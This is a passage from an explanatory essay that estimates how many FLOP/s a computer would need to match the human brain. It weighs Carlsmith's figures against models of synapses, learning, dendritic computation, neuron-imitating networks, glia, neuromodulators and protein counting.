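Some methods, called second-order methods, also measure how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. In their full form, they use a table with an entry for every pair of weights, or 10^28 entries for 10^14 synapses. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses second-order methods.

In 2016, Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a model of a synapse with several internal variables that influence one another, some of which change quickly and others slowly. In simpler models, if a synapse changes easily, new experiences soon overwrite old memories, but if it changes slowly, it learns little. The additional variables let the synapse respond to recent events without losing older ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that it requires 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with a single variable. In one test, Kaplanis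 and colleagues added 30 variables to each synapse of an artificial learning system, which then forgot less and took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

Physical rewiring probably takes little compute to simulate because it is rare. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, disappeared over two weeks, and a similar share formed. Even at 0.1 spikes per second, a synapse receives about 120,000 spikes in that time. If human synapses turn over at a similar rate, they receive more than two million spikes for each spine the brain replaces, so a computer could use two million operations to simulate each replacement without doubling the lowest compute estimate.

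Slow changes can still take a lot of computation to model, though. A synapse might strengthen only occasionally but register every spike to determine when, and some forms of plasticity depend on differences of a few milliseconds in the timing of spikes. Carlsmith therefore allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, the same maximum as for transmission.

### A central case

A central estimate uses 3 × 10^14 synapses and an average rate of 0.3 Hz, both near the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. This gives about 9 × 10^13 synaptic events per second. The estimate includes 10 FLOP for each event: one for the addition, five for a Hebbian rule, and four for random release or other details. It also includes an Izhikevich model for each of 86 billion neurons.

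| Part of the model | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses and learning | 3 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 10 | 0.9 × 10^15 |
| Firing decisions | 8.6 × 10^10 × 13,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Total | | 2.0 × 10^15 |

Carlsmith gives a median of about 10^15 for models of roughly this kind, so the two estimates agree to within a factor of two. This is unsurprising, because they share most of their assumptions.

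The estimate depends more on the choice of neuron model than on the firing rate. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 Hz in human recordings, many of them from patients. A rate of 2 Hz would raise the total to about 7 × 10^15, while using Hodgkin–Huxley neurons at the original firing rate would raise it to 10^17.

Carlsmith gives nearly the same range, 10^13 to 10^17, for synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning. These are not three independent lines of evidence, because Carlsmith started from one FLOP per synaptic event and then noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover many of the other models.

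### Events or time steps

All the low estimates for synapses depend on doing no work at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per step, the cost is:

(10^14 to 10^15) × 1,000 × 1 = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s

The least demanding calculation of this kind therefore requires as much computing power as Carlsmith's most demanding one. At firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, a spike arrives in only one of every 1,000 to 10,000 time steps, and the computer adds zero in the rest.

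Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimate for a network of spiking neurons is at the top of this range, at 10^18 FLOPS as listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Carlsmith points out that this figure does not fit the method Sandberg and Bostrom used for other levels of detail. They assumed 10^15 elements, 10 FLOP per element per step and 1,000 steps per second, which would give 10^19 FLOPS.

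*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) takes a similar approach without using time steps. It counts 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each time a neuron could fire, and assumes that neurons could fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the maximum rate allowed by the short pause after each spike. For 86 billion neurons, this gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. With average rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, the same method would give 8.6 × 10^12 to 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* also mentions counting one FLOP each time a neuron or connection could fire, but adopts Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s instead.

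A computer simulating a synapse can skip the time steps between spikes if nothing changes during them. If some quantity fades at a steady rate after each spike, the computer can wait for the next spike and then work out in one calculation how much it has faded. But if the synapse keeps responding to the receiving cell's changing voltage, or if its molecules interact in ways that no simple formula can summarise, the computer has to simulate the synapse at every step.

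Many AI chips waste computation multiplying by zero, and some newer designs try to avoid this. Carlsmith treats this waste as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain. That is reasonable for the simple addition model, and at least one large brain simulation has already updated neurons at regular time steps and synapses only when signals arrive. It is much less certain that the same reasoning applies to learning, because nobody knows which of a synapse's internal variables matter.

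### Why the range may be too high

The brain may use many neurons to represent one variable. Researchers who record from a thousand neurons at once can describe the neurons' activity at each moment with a thousand numbers, but far fewer are usually enough because that activity tends to rise and fall together. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), whose work Carlsmith cites, put the figure at about ten for local networks of thousands of neurons. Neuroscientists call the smaller set of possible activity patterns a neural manifold.

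One explanation is noise. If 100 unreliable neurons carry the same signal and their errors are independent, averaging their outputs makes the error ten times smaller. A digital computer could store the signal once, without noise, so it might need far fewer operations. Carlsmith did not work out how many, but with more time he would have investigated this first.

The actual saving could be much smaller, though. Laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, which may not require many different patterns of activity. A network that uses ten variables in one task might use a different ten in another, and a model of the whole brain would need all of them.

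Carlsmith also tried the same method on a computer chip. NVIDIA's V100 GPU has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10^14. This estimate is 200,000 times too high because each arithmetic operation takes many transistors. Neurons and synapses might work together in a similar way, but nobody knows whether they do.

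Some people are born without a cerebellum, which normally contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith mentions reports that a few of them had little or no intellectual impairment, which might suggest that a computer could leave the cerebellum out. In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call the idea that a person can be unimpaired without a cerebellum a "neuromyth". They write that in every well-studied case the person had both movement problems, such as late walking and slurred speech, and cognitive problems, such as late language and poor school results.

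There is little evidence on how well people manage without a cerebellum. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a case study of one patient, notes that few such patients survive and that the data on their behaviour are inconsistent. Many also have small remnants of the cerebellum. Even if a person without one managed well in daily life, this would not show that a model can leave it out, because F has to be enough for every task a brain can do. Carlsmith suggests that neurosurgery and calligraphy may depend on the cerebellum.

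Leaving out the cerebellum would not reduce the compute for synapses much. Its granule cells each have so few excitatory inputs that together they receive at most 3 × 10^11, less than 1% of even the lowest estimate for the brain's synapses. Their axons form further synapses on other cells, but the cerebellum still has only about 10% of the brain's mass. The main reduction would be in the compute for firing decisions. If the compute for synapses stayed the same, the central estimate would fall from 2.0 × 10^15 to about 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

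### Why the range may be too low

Owls locate sounds partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear. Neurons in the owl's auditory system change their firing rates when this difference changes by less than ten microseconds, a hundredth of the length of a spike. If every synapse in a human brain needed an update every ten microseconds, the updates would require 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Few circuits probably need this much precision. Fine timing also adds much less computation if the computer can skip the quiet periods between spikes, because an event-based model can record the exact time of each spike without recalculating everything in between. Some evidence also suggests that the brain does not depend on the exact timing of single spikes. When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike in a large simulated network, its whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. Real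 brains keep working despite plenty of noise that shifts spikes, so they probably don't rely on patterns this fragile.

The computation needed for learning is harder to bound. Synapses contain many interacting molecules, some of which may carry out learning rules that would take more than 100 FLOP per event to reproduce. Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Such possibilities could become serious arguments if they were shown to solve a specific problem, as the variables that Benna and Fusi added to the synapse did for memory. A problem that only a synapse requiring much more computation could solve would be good evidence for a higher estimate.

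Carlsmith argues that not knowing how the brain learns is no reason, by itself, to expect it to need more compute. That is fair for a best guess, but the lack of knowledge matters more for the top of the range, which is supposed to be enough for whatever the brain does. Complicated synapses, complicated dendrites and important chemical signals would each raise the compute required. Carlsmith points out that these possibilities are not independent, so the chance that at least one of them holds is lower than it would be if they were. If evolution produced elaborate computation in synapses, it probably did so in dendrites too, and if simple models are enough for one, they are more likely to be enough for the other.

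## How much a single neuron computes

Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on its dendrites, which can be hundreds of micrometres long and have their own ion channels. The central estimate leaves out this structure and treats each neuron as a single point where all the inputs add up. If the dendrites process signals before passing them to the cell body, one neuron might compute as much as a small network, and imitating a brain might take far more than 10^17 FLOP/s. One calculation based on this idea gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

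### How a branch can do more than add

Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors. These receptors let ions through only if neurotransmitter has bound to them and the voltage nearby is already raised, because magnesium ions block their channels at the resting voltage. The current entering at one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. This current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs can affect one another even if they arrive at slightly different times.

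Suppose, with invented numbers, that one active synapse raises the voltage at the cell body by 1. Eight active synapses on eight different branches raise it by 8. If all eight are close together on one branch, they may raise the local voltage enough to open NMDA channels. The open channels raise the local voltage further, which opens more channels, and the voltage at the cell body rises by 15. Neuroscientists call this self-reinforcing local rise an NMDA spike. Unlike the spikes that travel down an axon, it can stay within one branch. Thin branches can also produce local spikes through sodium channels, according to *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations*, and some large neurons produce a long calcium spike near the top of the dendritic tree.

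The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes how some branches of human neurons produce calcium spikes when either of two groups of inputs is active, but not when both are. This is the "exclusive or" operation. A simple threshold unit cannot perform it with any weights, because if each group alone is enough to make the unit fire, both together must be enough as well.

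### Imitating a neuron with a network

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel used much simpler networks to predict the average firing rate of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. A one-layer network, which adds up all the inputs before applying a single function, explained 82% of the variance in the firing rate. A two-layer network, in which each dendrite applies an S-shaped function to its own inputs and the cell body then combines the results, explained 94%. Even the one-layer network did fairly well, but an average rate is much easier to predict than the timing of each spike. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* extends the 2003 approach to basket cells, a type of inhibitory neuron.

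Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to predict a neuron's individual spikes to the millisecond. They started with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5, one of the deeper layers of a rat's cortex. They fed it random patterns of input spikes across its dendrites and recorded its output. They then trained temporal convolutional networks, artificial neural networks that pass recent inputs through several layers of units at each time step, to produce the same output from the same inputs.

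Beniaguev and colleagues scored each network by AUC, the area under the curve of correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A network with seven layers of 128 channels reached 0.9911. When they removed the NMDA currents from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough, so most of the added complexity came from the NMDA receptors.

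The Hebrew University's brain research centre, in ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, describes the result as 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons" for one cortical neuron. The seven-layer network has about 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If a computer uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, the cost is:

10^7 × 2 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron

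2 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain

Simulating a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, by comparison, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. The figure for the brain is about 900 times the benchmark speed of LineShine and exceeds 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Why the network is larger than the job

Multiplying by 10^11 assumes that every neuron is as complicated as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the larger cells in the cortex. Most of the brain's neurons are much simpler granule cells. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex reduces the total to 3.2 × 10^20, but this is still an overestimate, because many of those neurons are smaller than the cell that Beniaguev and colleagues simulated.

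More importantly, the size of the network gives only an upper bound on the computation needed to imitate the cell, and such a bound can be very loose. Beniaguev and colleagues first imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, using a network with a single hidden unit, and got an AUC of 0.997. The unit needed 8,000 weights because it predicted each millisecond from all 100 inputs over the previous 80 milliseconds. The same arithmetic as above gives 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s. The integrate-and-fire model itself needs only about 5 FLOP per millisecond, or 5,000 FLOP/s, plus one addition for each arriving spike. The network takes roughly 3,000 times as much computation as the model it imitates because it reprocesses the previous 80 milliseconds of input at every step instead of updating a running total.

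The number of parameters also depends on choices that have little to do with the neuron. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a network of the same type for a different simulated cell. That network has only four layers of 40 units, but 31 million parameters, mainly because it works in steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. According to the same paper, the original seven-layer network did almost as well with four layers.

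Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a model that keeps running totals in about 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memories by combining them with the new inputs. On the data from the same simulated rat neuron, this model passed an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 parameters. A second version first adds up the inputs along each of 45 branches and gives only these totals to the small network. It needed about 8,000 parameters to pass the same AUC, and a smaller variant needed 5,329.

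The table applies the same rule, two operations per parameter per millisecond, to each network. Spieler and colleagues used an LSTM, a standard type of artificial network with memory, for comparison.

| Network | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | For 16 billion cortical neurons | For 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 |
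| LSTM | 266,000 | 5.3 × 10^8 | 8.5 × 10^18 | 5.3 × 10^19 |
| Leaky memory model | 53,000 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Leaky memory model with branches | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 2.6 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

The estimate falls by a factor of nearly 1,900 from the first row to the last, although all five networks imitate the same cell about equally well. It could fall further, because about 4,500 of the 8,104 parameters in the fourth row are weights for individual synapses, which a computer needs only when a spike arrives. Leaving these weights out of the millisecond updates gives about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the cortex, close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

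The branch version works because neighbouring inputs in the data usually sat on the same dendrite. When Spieler and colleagues ignored this arrangement, the model did worse. The branch version's success suggests that inputs within a branch mostly add up, and that the complicated part is how the branches combine. The small network in the middle is still necessary, because removing its hidden layer made the predictions significantly worse. A plain integrate-and-fire model fitted to the same data scored only 0.91.

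### How good an imitation has to be

All these figures depend on the choice of 0.991 as good enough. That threshold is less strict than it sounds because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, only one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike, so a network that wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the other milliseconds would produce about two false spikes for each real one. Imitating a brain that relied on every spike would require much greater accuracy, and probably a larger network.

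The brain may tolerate a much less accurate approximation of a neuron. Predicting every spike of a neuron may take more computation than the neuron's useful work, just as predicting the voltage on every wire in a pocket calculator takes far more arithmetic than adding two numbers. Spieler and colleagues similarly note that neurons in the brain don't have to imitate other neurons. ELSC doesn't determine which of a neuron's computational abilities the brain uses, and leaves that to future work. Estimates based on network models of the retina have the same problem.

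The target in these tests was also a simulated neuron rather than a living one, and its inputs were random. Real inputs may be more orderly. If they rarely set off local spikes, a simpler model would be enough. But if related inputs tend to sit next to each other on the dendrites, random inputs could understate what the dendrites contribute.

### What the shape of the tree implies

Carlsmith discusses an argument that dendritic computation should add little to the total, because a dendritic tree has many more inputs than branches. Imagine a neuron with 1,000 inputs, where adding each input takes 1 FLOP and applying a non-linear function takes 10. A point neuron adds everything and applies one function:

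1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

Now divide the inputs among ten dendritic subunits of 100 each. The subunits still perform 1,000 additions between them, and each then applies its own function, which takes another 100 FLOP. The cell body adds the ten results and applies a final function:

1,000 + 100 + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The ten subunits increase the computation by only 11%. Even in the most extreme tree, where inputs join two at a time and each junction applies its own function, there are only 999 junctions. The total is then about 12,000 FLOP, twelve times that of the point neuron. So if processing at each junction is simple, the number of inputs limits how much computation the branches can add.

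However, this argument assumes that the computer processes all 1,000 inputs every time the neuron updates, which the low estimates in the previous section avoid. If each synapse receives 0.3 spikes per second and the computer works on it only when a spike arrives, the 1,000 inputs take just 300 FLOP/s. The non-linear functions may still need updating every millisecond. If so, with the same FLOPs per operation as before, the point neuron takes 10,300 FLOP/s and the neuron with ten subunits takes 120,300, nearly twelve times as much. An estimate that counts computation at synapses only when spikes arrive therefore cannot also treat the branches as negligible, unless they too can be updated only when spikes arrive.

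The argument also fails if each subunit does something, such as keeping several interacting memories, that takes much more computation than applying a simple function. And it depends on signals flowing only from the tips of the tree towards the cell body. Spikes also travel backwards into the dendrites, where they change how the branches respond to later inputs, so a faithful model might have to send information both ways.

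### Human and rat neurons

Beniaguev and colleagues simulated a rat neuron, and human neurons are larger. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared the two species in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (*PNAS*, 2026). They trained a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to imitate each neuron and measured how well it did, whereas the earlier method looked for a network large enough to imitate the cell. The worse the network's predictions, the more complex they considered the neuron.

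They converted the AUC into a functional complexity index:

FCI = log10(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. The average index was 0.38 for twelve simulated human neurons and 0.22 for twelve simulated rat neurons. Every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron.

Part of the difference comes from the shape of the cells. The total area of the dendrites explained 74% of the variation in the index. Most of the rest comes from the synapses, since human neurons seem to have more NMDA receptors, which also respond more steeply to voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all the cells rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank substantially but did not disappear. Some of the evidence for these synaptic differences is disputed, and their paper cites a 2022 study that suggests the opposite.

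The index makes the difference look larger than it is. An index of 0.38 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.994, and an index of 0.22 to about 0.997. According to the data release, *FCI neuron TCNs*, the three-layer network scored at least 0.992 on every human cell in the published comparison, above the 0.991 that counted as good enough for the rat cell. However, the newer simulations used different test data, and their dendrites were passive apart from the synapses, so they could not produce the calcium spikes of the original model. The scores therefore do not show that three layers would have been enough in the earlier work.

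The comparison suggests that a human neuron needs a larger network than a rat neuron for an equally good imitation, but it does not show how much larger, because the network stayed the same size throughout. The review of human neuron models gives a number that is more usable in a FLOP/s estimate. A simulated human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. If the FLOP/s needed rise in proportion to the number of subunits, a human neuron would need less than twice as many as a rat neuron.

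### Dendrites in living mice

Everything so far depends on simulated cells. *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi, Terada and colleagues, *Science*, July 2026) reports recordings from the dendrites of mice as they ran through virtual environments looking for drops of water. The researchers used a fast imaging method that shows voltage as changes in light to record from place cells in CA3, a part of the hippocampus. Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

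In a familiar environment, the dendrites' activity mostly matched the cell body's. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell body soon changed its activity, but some dendrites kept the old pattern. When they changed the whole environment, dendrites far from the cell body changed first, and the cell body caught up after the mouse had explored for a while. The researchers concluded that the dendritic tree contains several independent units that can link to the cell body or separate from it depending on the task. Attila Losonczy, who led the study, said in UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026) that this division of labour dramatically increases the brain's computational capacity.

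The recordings don't fully support that conclusion. CA3 neurons are densely connected to one another, so a dendrite might change before its cell body because other neurons have already changed and are sending it different signals. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, raises this possibility in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026). In that case, other neurons would be doing some of the computation attributed to the dendrite, and an estimate that already includes those neurons would count it twice.

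Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, recorded from the cell bodies and several dendrites of neurons in the upper layers of the mouse cortex. The voltage rose and fell together across the visible branches. Brief events confined to a single branch occurred about three times a minute in awake mice, and none triggered a spike at the cell body. They concluded that these dendrites act largely as one electrical unit. However, the awake mice were resting quietly, and a demanding task might make the branches act more independently. The method also reached only the upper dendrites, so it could have missed independent activity in the lower ones.

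Neither set of recordings includes a count of operations, but a rough calculation shows how much independent dendrites could matter. Give each of the 16 billion cortical neurons 25 dendritic units, the number of simultaneous NMDA spikes in the simulated human cell, and run an Izhikevich model for every unit at 13,000 FLOP/s:

1.6 × 10^10 × 25 × 13,000 = 5.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Adding this to the central estimate of 2.0 × 10^15 gives 7.2 × 10^15, between three and four times as much. The total would pass 10^17 only if each unit took about 19 times as much computation as an Izhikevich neuron. That could happen if dendrites store their own memories, as Losonczy suggests in Halilovic's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, and if each memory takes many variables to reproduce.

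## Glia, chemical signals and molecules inside cells

The estimates so far cover spikes, synapses and the voltages in a neuron's branches. Brains also use other signals. Glia respond to neurons and influence them, some chemicals drift through the tissue and act on many cells at once, and proteins react with one another inside every cell.

For each of these signals, Carlsmith asks separately whether it matters to behaviour and whether modelling it would add much to an estimate that already covers synapses, firing decisions and learning. Caffeine makes people more alert by blocking receptors for a chemical called adenosine, so adenosine clearly matters to behaviour. But if adenosine mostly makes large groups of neurons more or less active together, a program could represent its effect with very few numbers.

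Carlsmith guesses that glia, chemical signals and molecules inside cells add little to the brain's computational capacity, because each is slower than a spike, less precisely targeted, rarer, or less clearly involved in any task. Carlsmith also relies on neuroscientists' tendency to treat these mechanisms as secondary, but admits that this may reflect outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments.

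### Astrocytes

Astrocytes are star-shaped glia whose thin arms wrap around synapses and blood vessels. They do not fire spikes, but the calcium level inside them rises, sometimes in one arm and sometimes throughout the cell, and this can make them release chemicals that act on neurons.

Some of the best evidence that this affects behaviour comes from zebrafish larvae. Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019, *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*) put the fish in a virtual environment where the scenery normally moved as they swam. When the scenery stopped responding, the fish kept trying for tens of seconds, then gave up and stayed passive for about as long. Neurons that release norepinephrine responded to the failed attempts and activated the fish's astrocytes. Normal fish rarely pause, but fish with overactive astrocytes spent more than half their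 time passive, according to Janelia's *Frustrated Fish Give Up Thanks to Glia, Not Just Neurons*.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced the chemical route by which norepinephrine leads fish to give up swimming. Norepinephrine first makes the fish swim harder. It also raises calcium in the astrocytes, which release ATP, the molecule that also carries energy inside cells. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which activates hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming. When the researchers gave the astrocytes an extra pump to remove calcium, less ATP appeared and the fish stayed passive for less time. Caffeine also made the fish less likely to give up.

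According to a 2021 review, *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function*, convincing evidence would come from watching the calcium in an awake animal, reducing it by a genetic change to the astrocytes alone, and seeing whether behaviour changes. The fish experiments come close to this standard. In mice, Lefton and colleagues (2025) found that norepinephrine changes synapses without acting on the neurons' own receptors. The synapses stopped responding to norepinephrine when the researchers deleted the astrocytes' receptors for it. Chen and colleagues caution that in many other cases researchers still dispute whether ATP and adenosine from astrocytes affect behaviour.

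Modelling the fish's decision to give up might take almost no computation. The astrocytes respond to norepinephrine nearly in unison, and the effect lasts for tens of seconds, so a program could perhaps keep one running total of failed attempts and suppress swimming when the total got too high.

Other astrocyte signals are faster and more local. Carlsmith cites evidence that astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse and that some calcium responses begin about 120 milliseconds after neurons become active. The amount of computation needed to model these signals depends on whether a simulation can treat each astrocyte as a unit or has to include every point where it touches a synapse.

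The brain has about as many glia as neurons, and Carlsmith reports that 20% to 40% of glia are astrocytes, or roughly 25 billion cells. Running an Izhikevich model for each astrocyte, at 13,000 FLOP/s, would take 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a sixth of the central estimate of 2.0 × 10^15. This is probably an overestimate, because astrocytes are so slow.

Following every contact is far more demanding. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a human astrocyte influences about two million synapses, but this cannot be the average. Astrocytes occupy separate territories, so 25 billion of them with two million synapses each would need 5 × 10^16 synapses, at least fifty times as many as the brain has. With 3 × 10^14 synapses in total, the average is about 12,000 per astrocyte. If a computer updates the calcium level at each contact once a second, using 10 FLOP, the cost is:

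3 × 10^14 × 1 × 10 = 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

This alone is more than the central estimate, and following responses as fast as 120 milliseconds would take about ten times as much.

*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023) presents a theoretical network that would need even more. It stores memories in the coefficients that govern how calcium flows within an astrocyte, and doubling its size more than doubles its capacity. If each of an astrocyte's 12,000 contacts affected every other contact with its own adjustable strength, one multiplication and one addition per pair each second would take about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The paper shows that such a memory is possible in principle. Evidence that real astrocytes contain so many separately adjustable pathways would be a strong reason to raise the estimate, but calcium spreading from each contact to its neighbours would need far fewer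 pathways.

### Chemicals that spread through the tissue

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change the activity of whole groups of cells. Norepinephrine can act this way, as can neuropeptides, which are larger molecules that neurons release into the space between cells. Neuropeptides can last for minutes and travel hundreds of micrometres, while an ordinary neurotransmitter crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres. Nearly all neuropeptides act through receptors that set off chemical reactions inside the receiving cell, which takes longer than opening an ion channel directly.

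Neurons also release neuropeptides rarely. Carlsmith cites a study by Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig of neurons that send hormones into the blood from the pituitary gland. Each of these neurons' endings may release one packet of neuropeptide about every 400 spikes. At the central estimate's average firing rate of 0.3 Hz, 400 spikes would take 22 minutes.

There is no doubt that these chemicals matter, since they can change how a neuron responds to its inputs and reconfigure whole circuits. A rough calculation suggests that tracking them is cheap. Divide the brain's 1.5 million cubic millimetres into cubes 0.1 millimetres wide, and update the levels of 100 chemicals in each cube ten times a second at 10 FLOP per update:

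1.5 × 10^9 × 100 × 10 × 10 = 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s

Each neuron must then respond to the chemical levels around it. If this takes two operations per chemical, ten times a second, 86 billion neurons need another 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The total is just under a tenth of the central estimate.

Imprecise chemical signals might reduce the computation a model of the brain needs. Nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons produce, passes through cell membranes and reaches many synapses at once. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, quoted in Thagard's *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), conjectured that the brain may therefore adjust neighbouring synapses as a group. If so, a computer could apply one learning rule to the whole group.

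### Electrical synapses, electric fields and blood flow

Some neurons are connected by electrical synapses, channels that let ions pass directly from one cell to the other. These synapses work in a fraction of a millisecond, often in both directions, and carry small changes in voltage as well as spikes. They are less common than chemical synapses, but even a small number could take a lot of computation. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a model can treat each one as a connection that updates at every time step. If the average neuron had ten, a number made up for illustration, there would be 4.3 × 10^11 in total, since each connects two cells. At 4 FLOP per step and a thousand steps per second, they would need 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which would nearly double the central estimate. Carlsmith guesses that they add little, mainly because experts treat them as minor.

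Active neurons also create electric fields that can affect their neighbours. In one experiment that Carlsmith describes, a wave of activity crossed between two pieces of hippocampus that researchers had cut apart. But the fields usually change a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron's voltage must rise by about 15 millivolts to reach its firing threshold, and in a living brain the effect may be too small to matter amid the noise. The fields come from many cells and act on many cells, so two of Carlsmith's experts expected that accounting for them would take little computation, even if they matter. Simulating the fields in fine detail could still take a lot of computation.

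Blood flow responds to neural activity within hundreds of milliseconds, and a few researchers have proposed that it helps process information, for example by delivering nitric oxide. Most experts doubt this. Blood flow also changes over areas about 0.4 millimetres wide, so a model could represent it even more coarsely than neuromodulators.

### Counting molecules

Chemical reactions inside a neuron help determine which experiences change its synapses. In a note, Carlsmith mentions an estimate by the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla that a neuron performs about a million chemical "computations" per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is 8.6 × 10^16 per second. A chemical computation has no fixed value in FLOP, but if each took one FLOP, a neuron's chemistry would need about as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley model of its voltage, and the total would be near the top of Carlsmith's range.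 The estimate also does not show how many of these computations affect what the brain can do.

Thagard, a philosopher, reached a much higher figure, 10^23 calculations per second, while arguing that the forecasters Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had underestimated the brain. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, and some proteins work as on-off switches. Thagard multiplied a billion by 100 billion neurons, gave the result as 10^17 processors, and then multiplied that by a million, supposing that a neuron could influence a million others through hormones.

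The multiplication contains a mistake, because a billion times 100 billion is 10^20, not 10^17. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute repeats both the 10^17 proteins and the 10^23 FLOPS. Correcting the mistake would raise the estimate to 10^26 FLOPS, but the method has larger problems. It includes no rate for protein activity, which implicitly sets the rate at once per second. It also multiplies every protein by a million hormonal links, although the links belong to the neuron as a whole.

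The table uses Thagard's own inputs and keeps the rate of once a second.

| What to count | Calculation | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every protein, times hormonal links | 10^9 × 10^11 × 10^6 | 10^26 |
| Every protein | 10^9 × 10^11 | 10^20 |
| Hormonal links between neurons | 10^11 × 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Each kind of protein in each neuron | 10^4 × 10^11 | 10^15 |

The last row is lower because a model can often record how many copies of a protein are in a given state instead of following each copy. A cell has only about 10,000 kinds of protein, with an average of 100,000 copies of each. Counting works less well in a small space such as a synapse, where there may be only a few copies of a protein and chance matters more.

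Counting proteins also doesn't distinguish thinking from the processes that keep cells alive. Liver cells contain about a billion proteins too, so the same method would give the liver an extremely high computing speed. Thagard conceded that it may not be legitimate to count every protein as a processor and that the number of hormonal links was unknown.

Sandberg and Bostrom's own estimate for simulating the brain's proteins is also 10^26 FLOPS, but they reached it differently. They divided the brain into 10^16 compartments, tracked 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each, and allowed 1,000 FLOP per chemical for each of 10,000 steps a second. Tracking individual molecules would take 10^43 FLOPS. Both estimates are for reproducing the chemistry in detail, which may not be necessary to match the brain's abilities.

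### Whether slow or low-energy signals need little computation

Carlsmith also uses energy as evidence that glia are secondary. A 2012 study by Zhu and colleagues estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and that neurons account for 96% of the energy used in the cortex's grey matter. It would be odd for glia to use so little energy if they did most of the brain's information processing. Their exact share is uncertain, since in Lennie's energy budget glia need 10% of the cortex's energy just to maintain their resting voltages.

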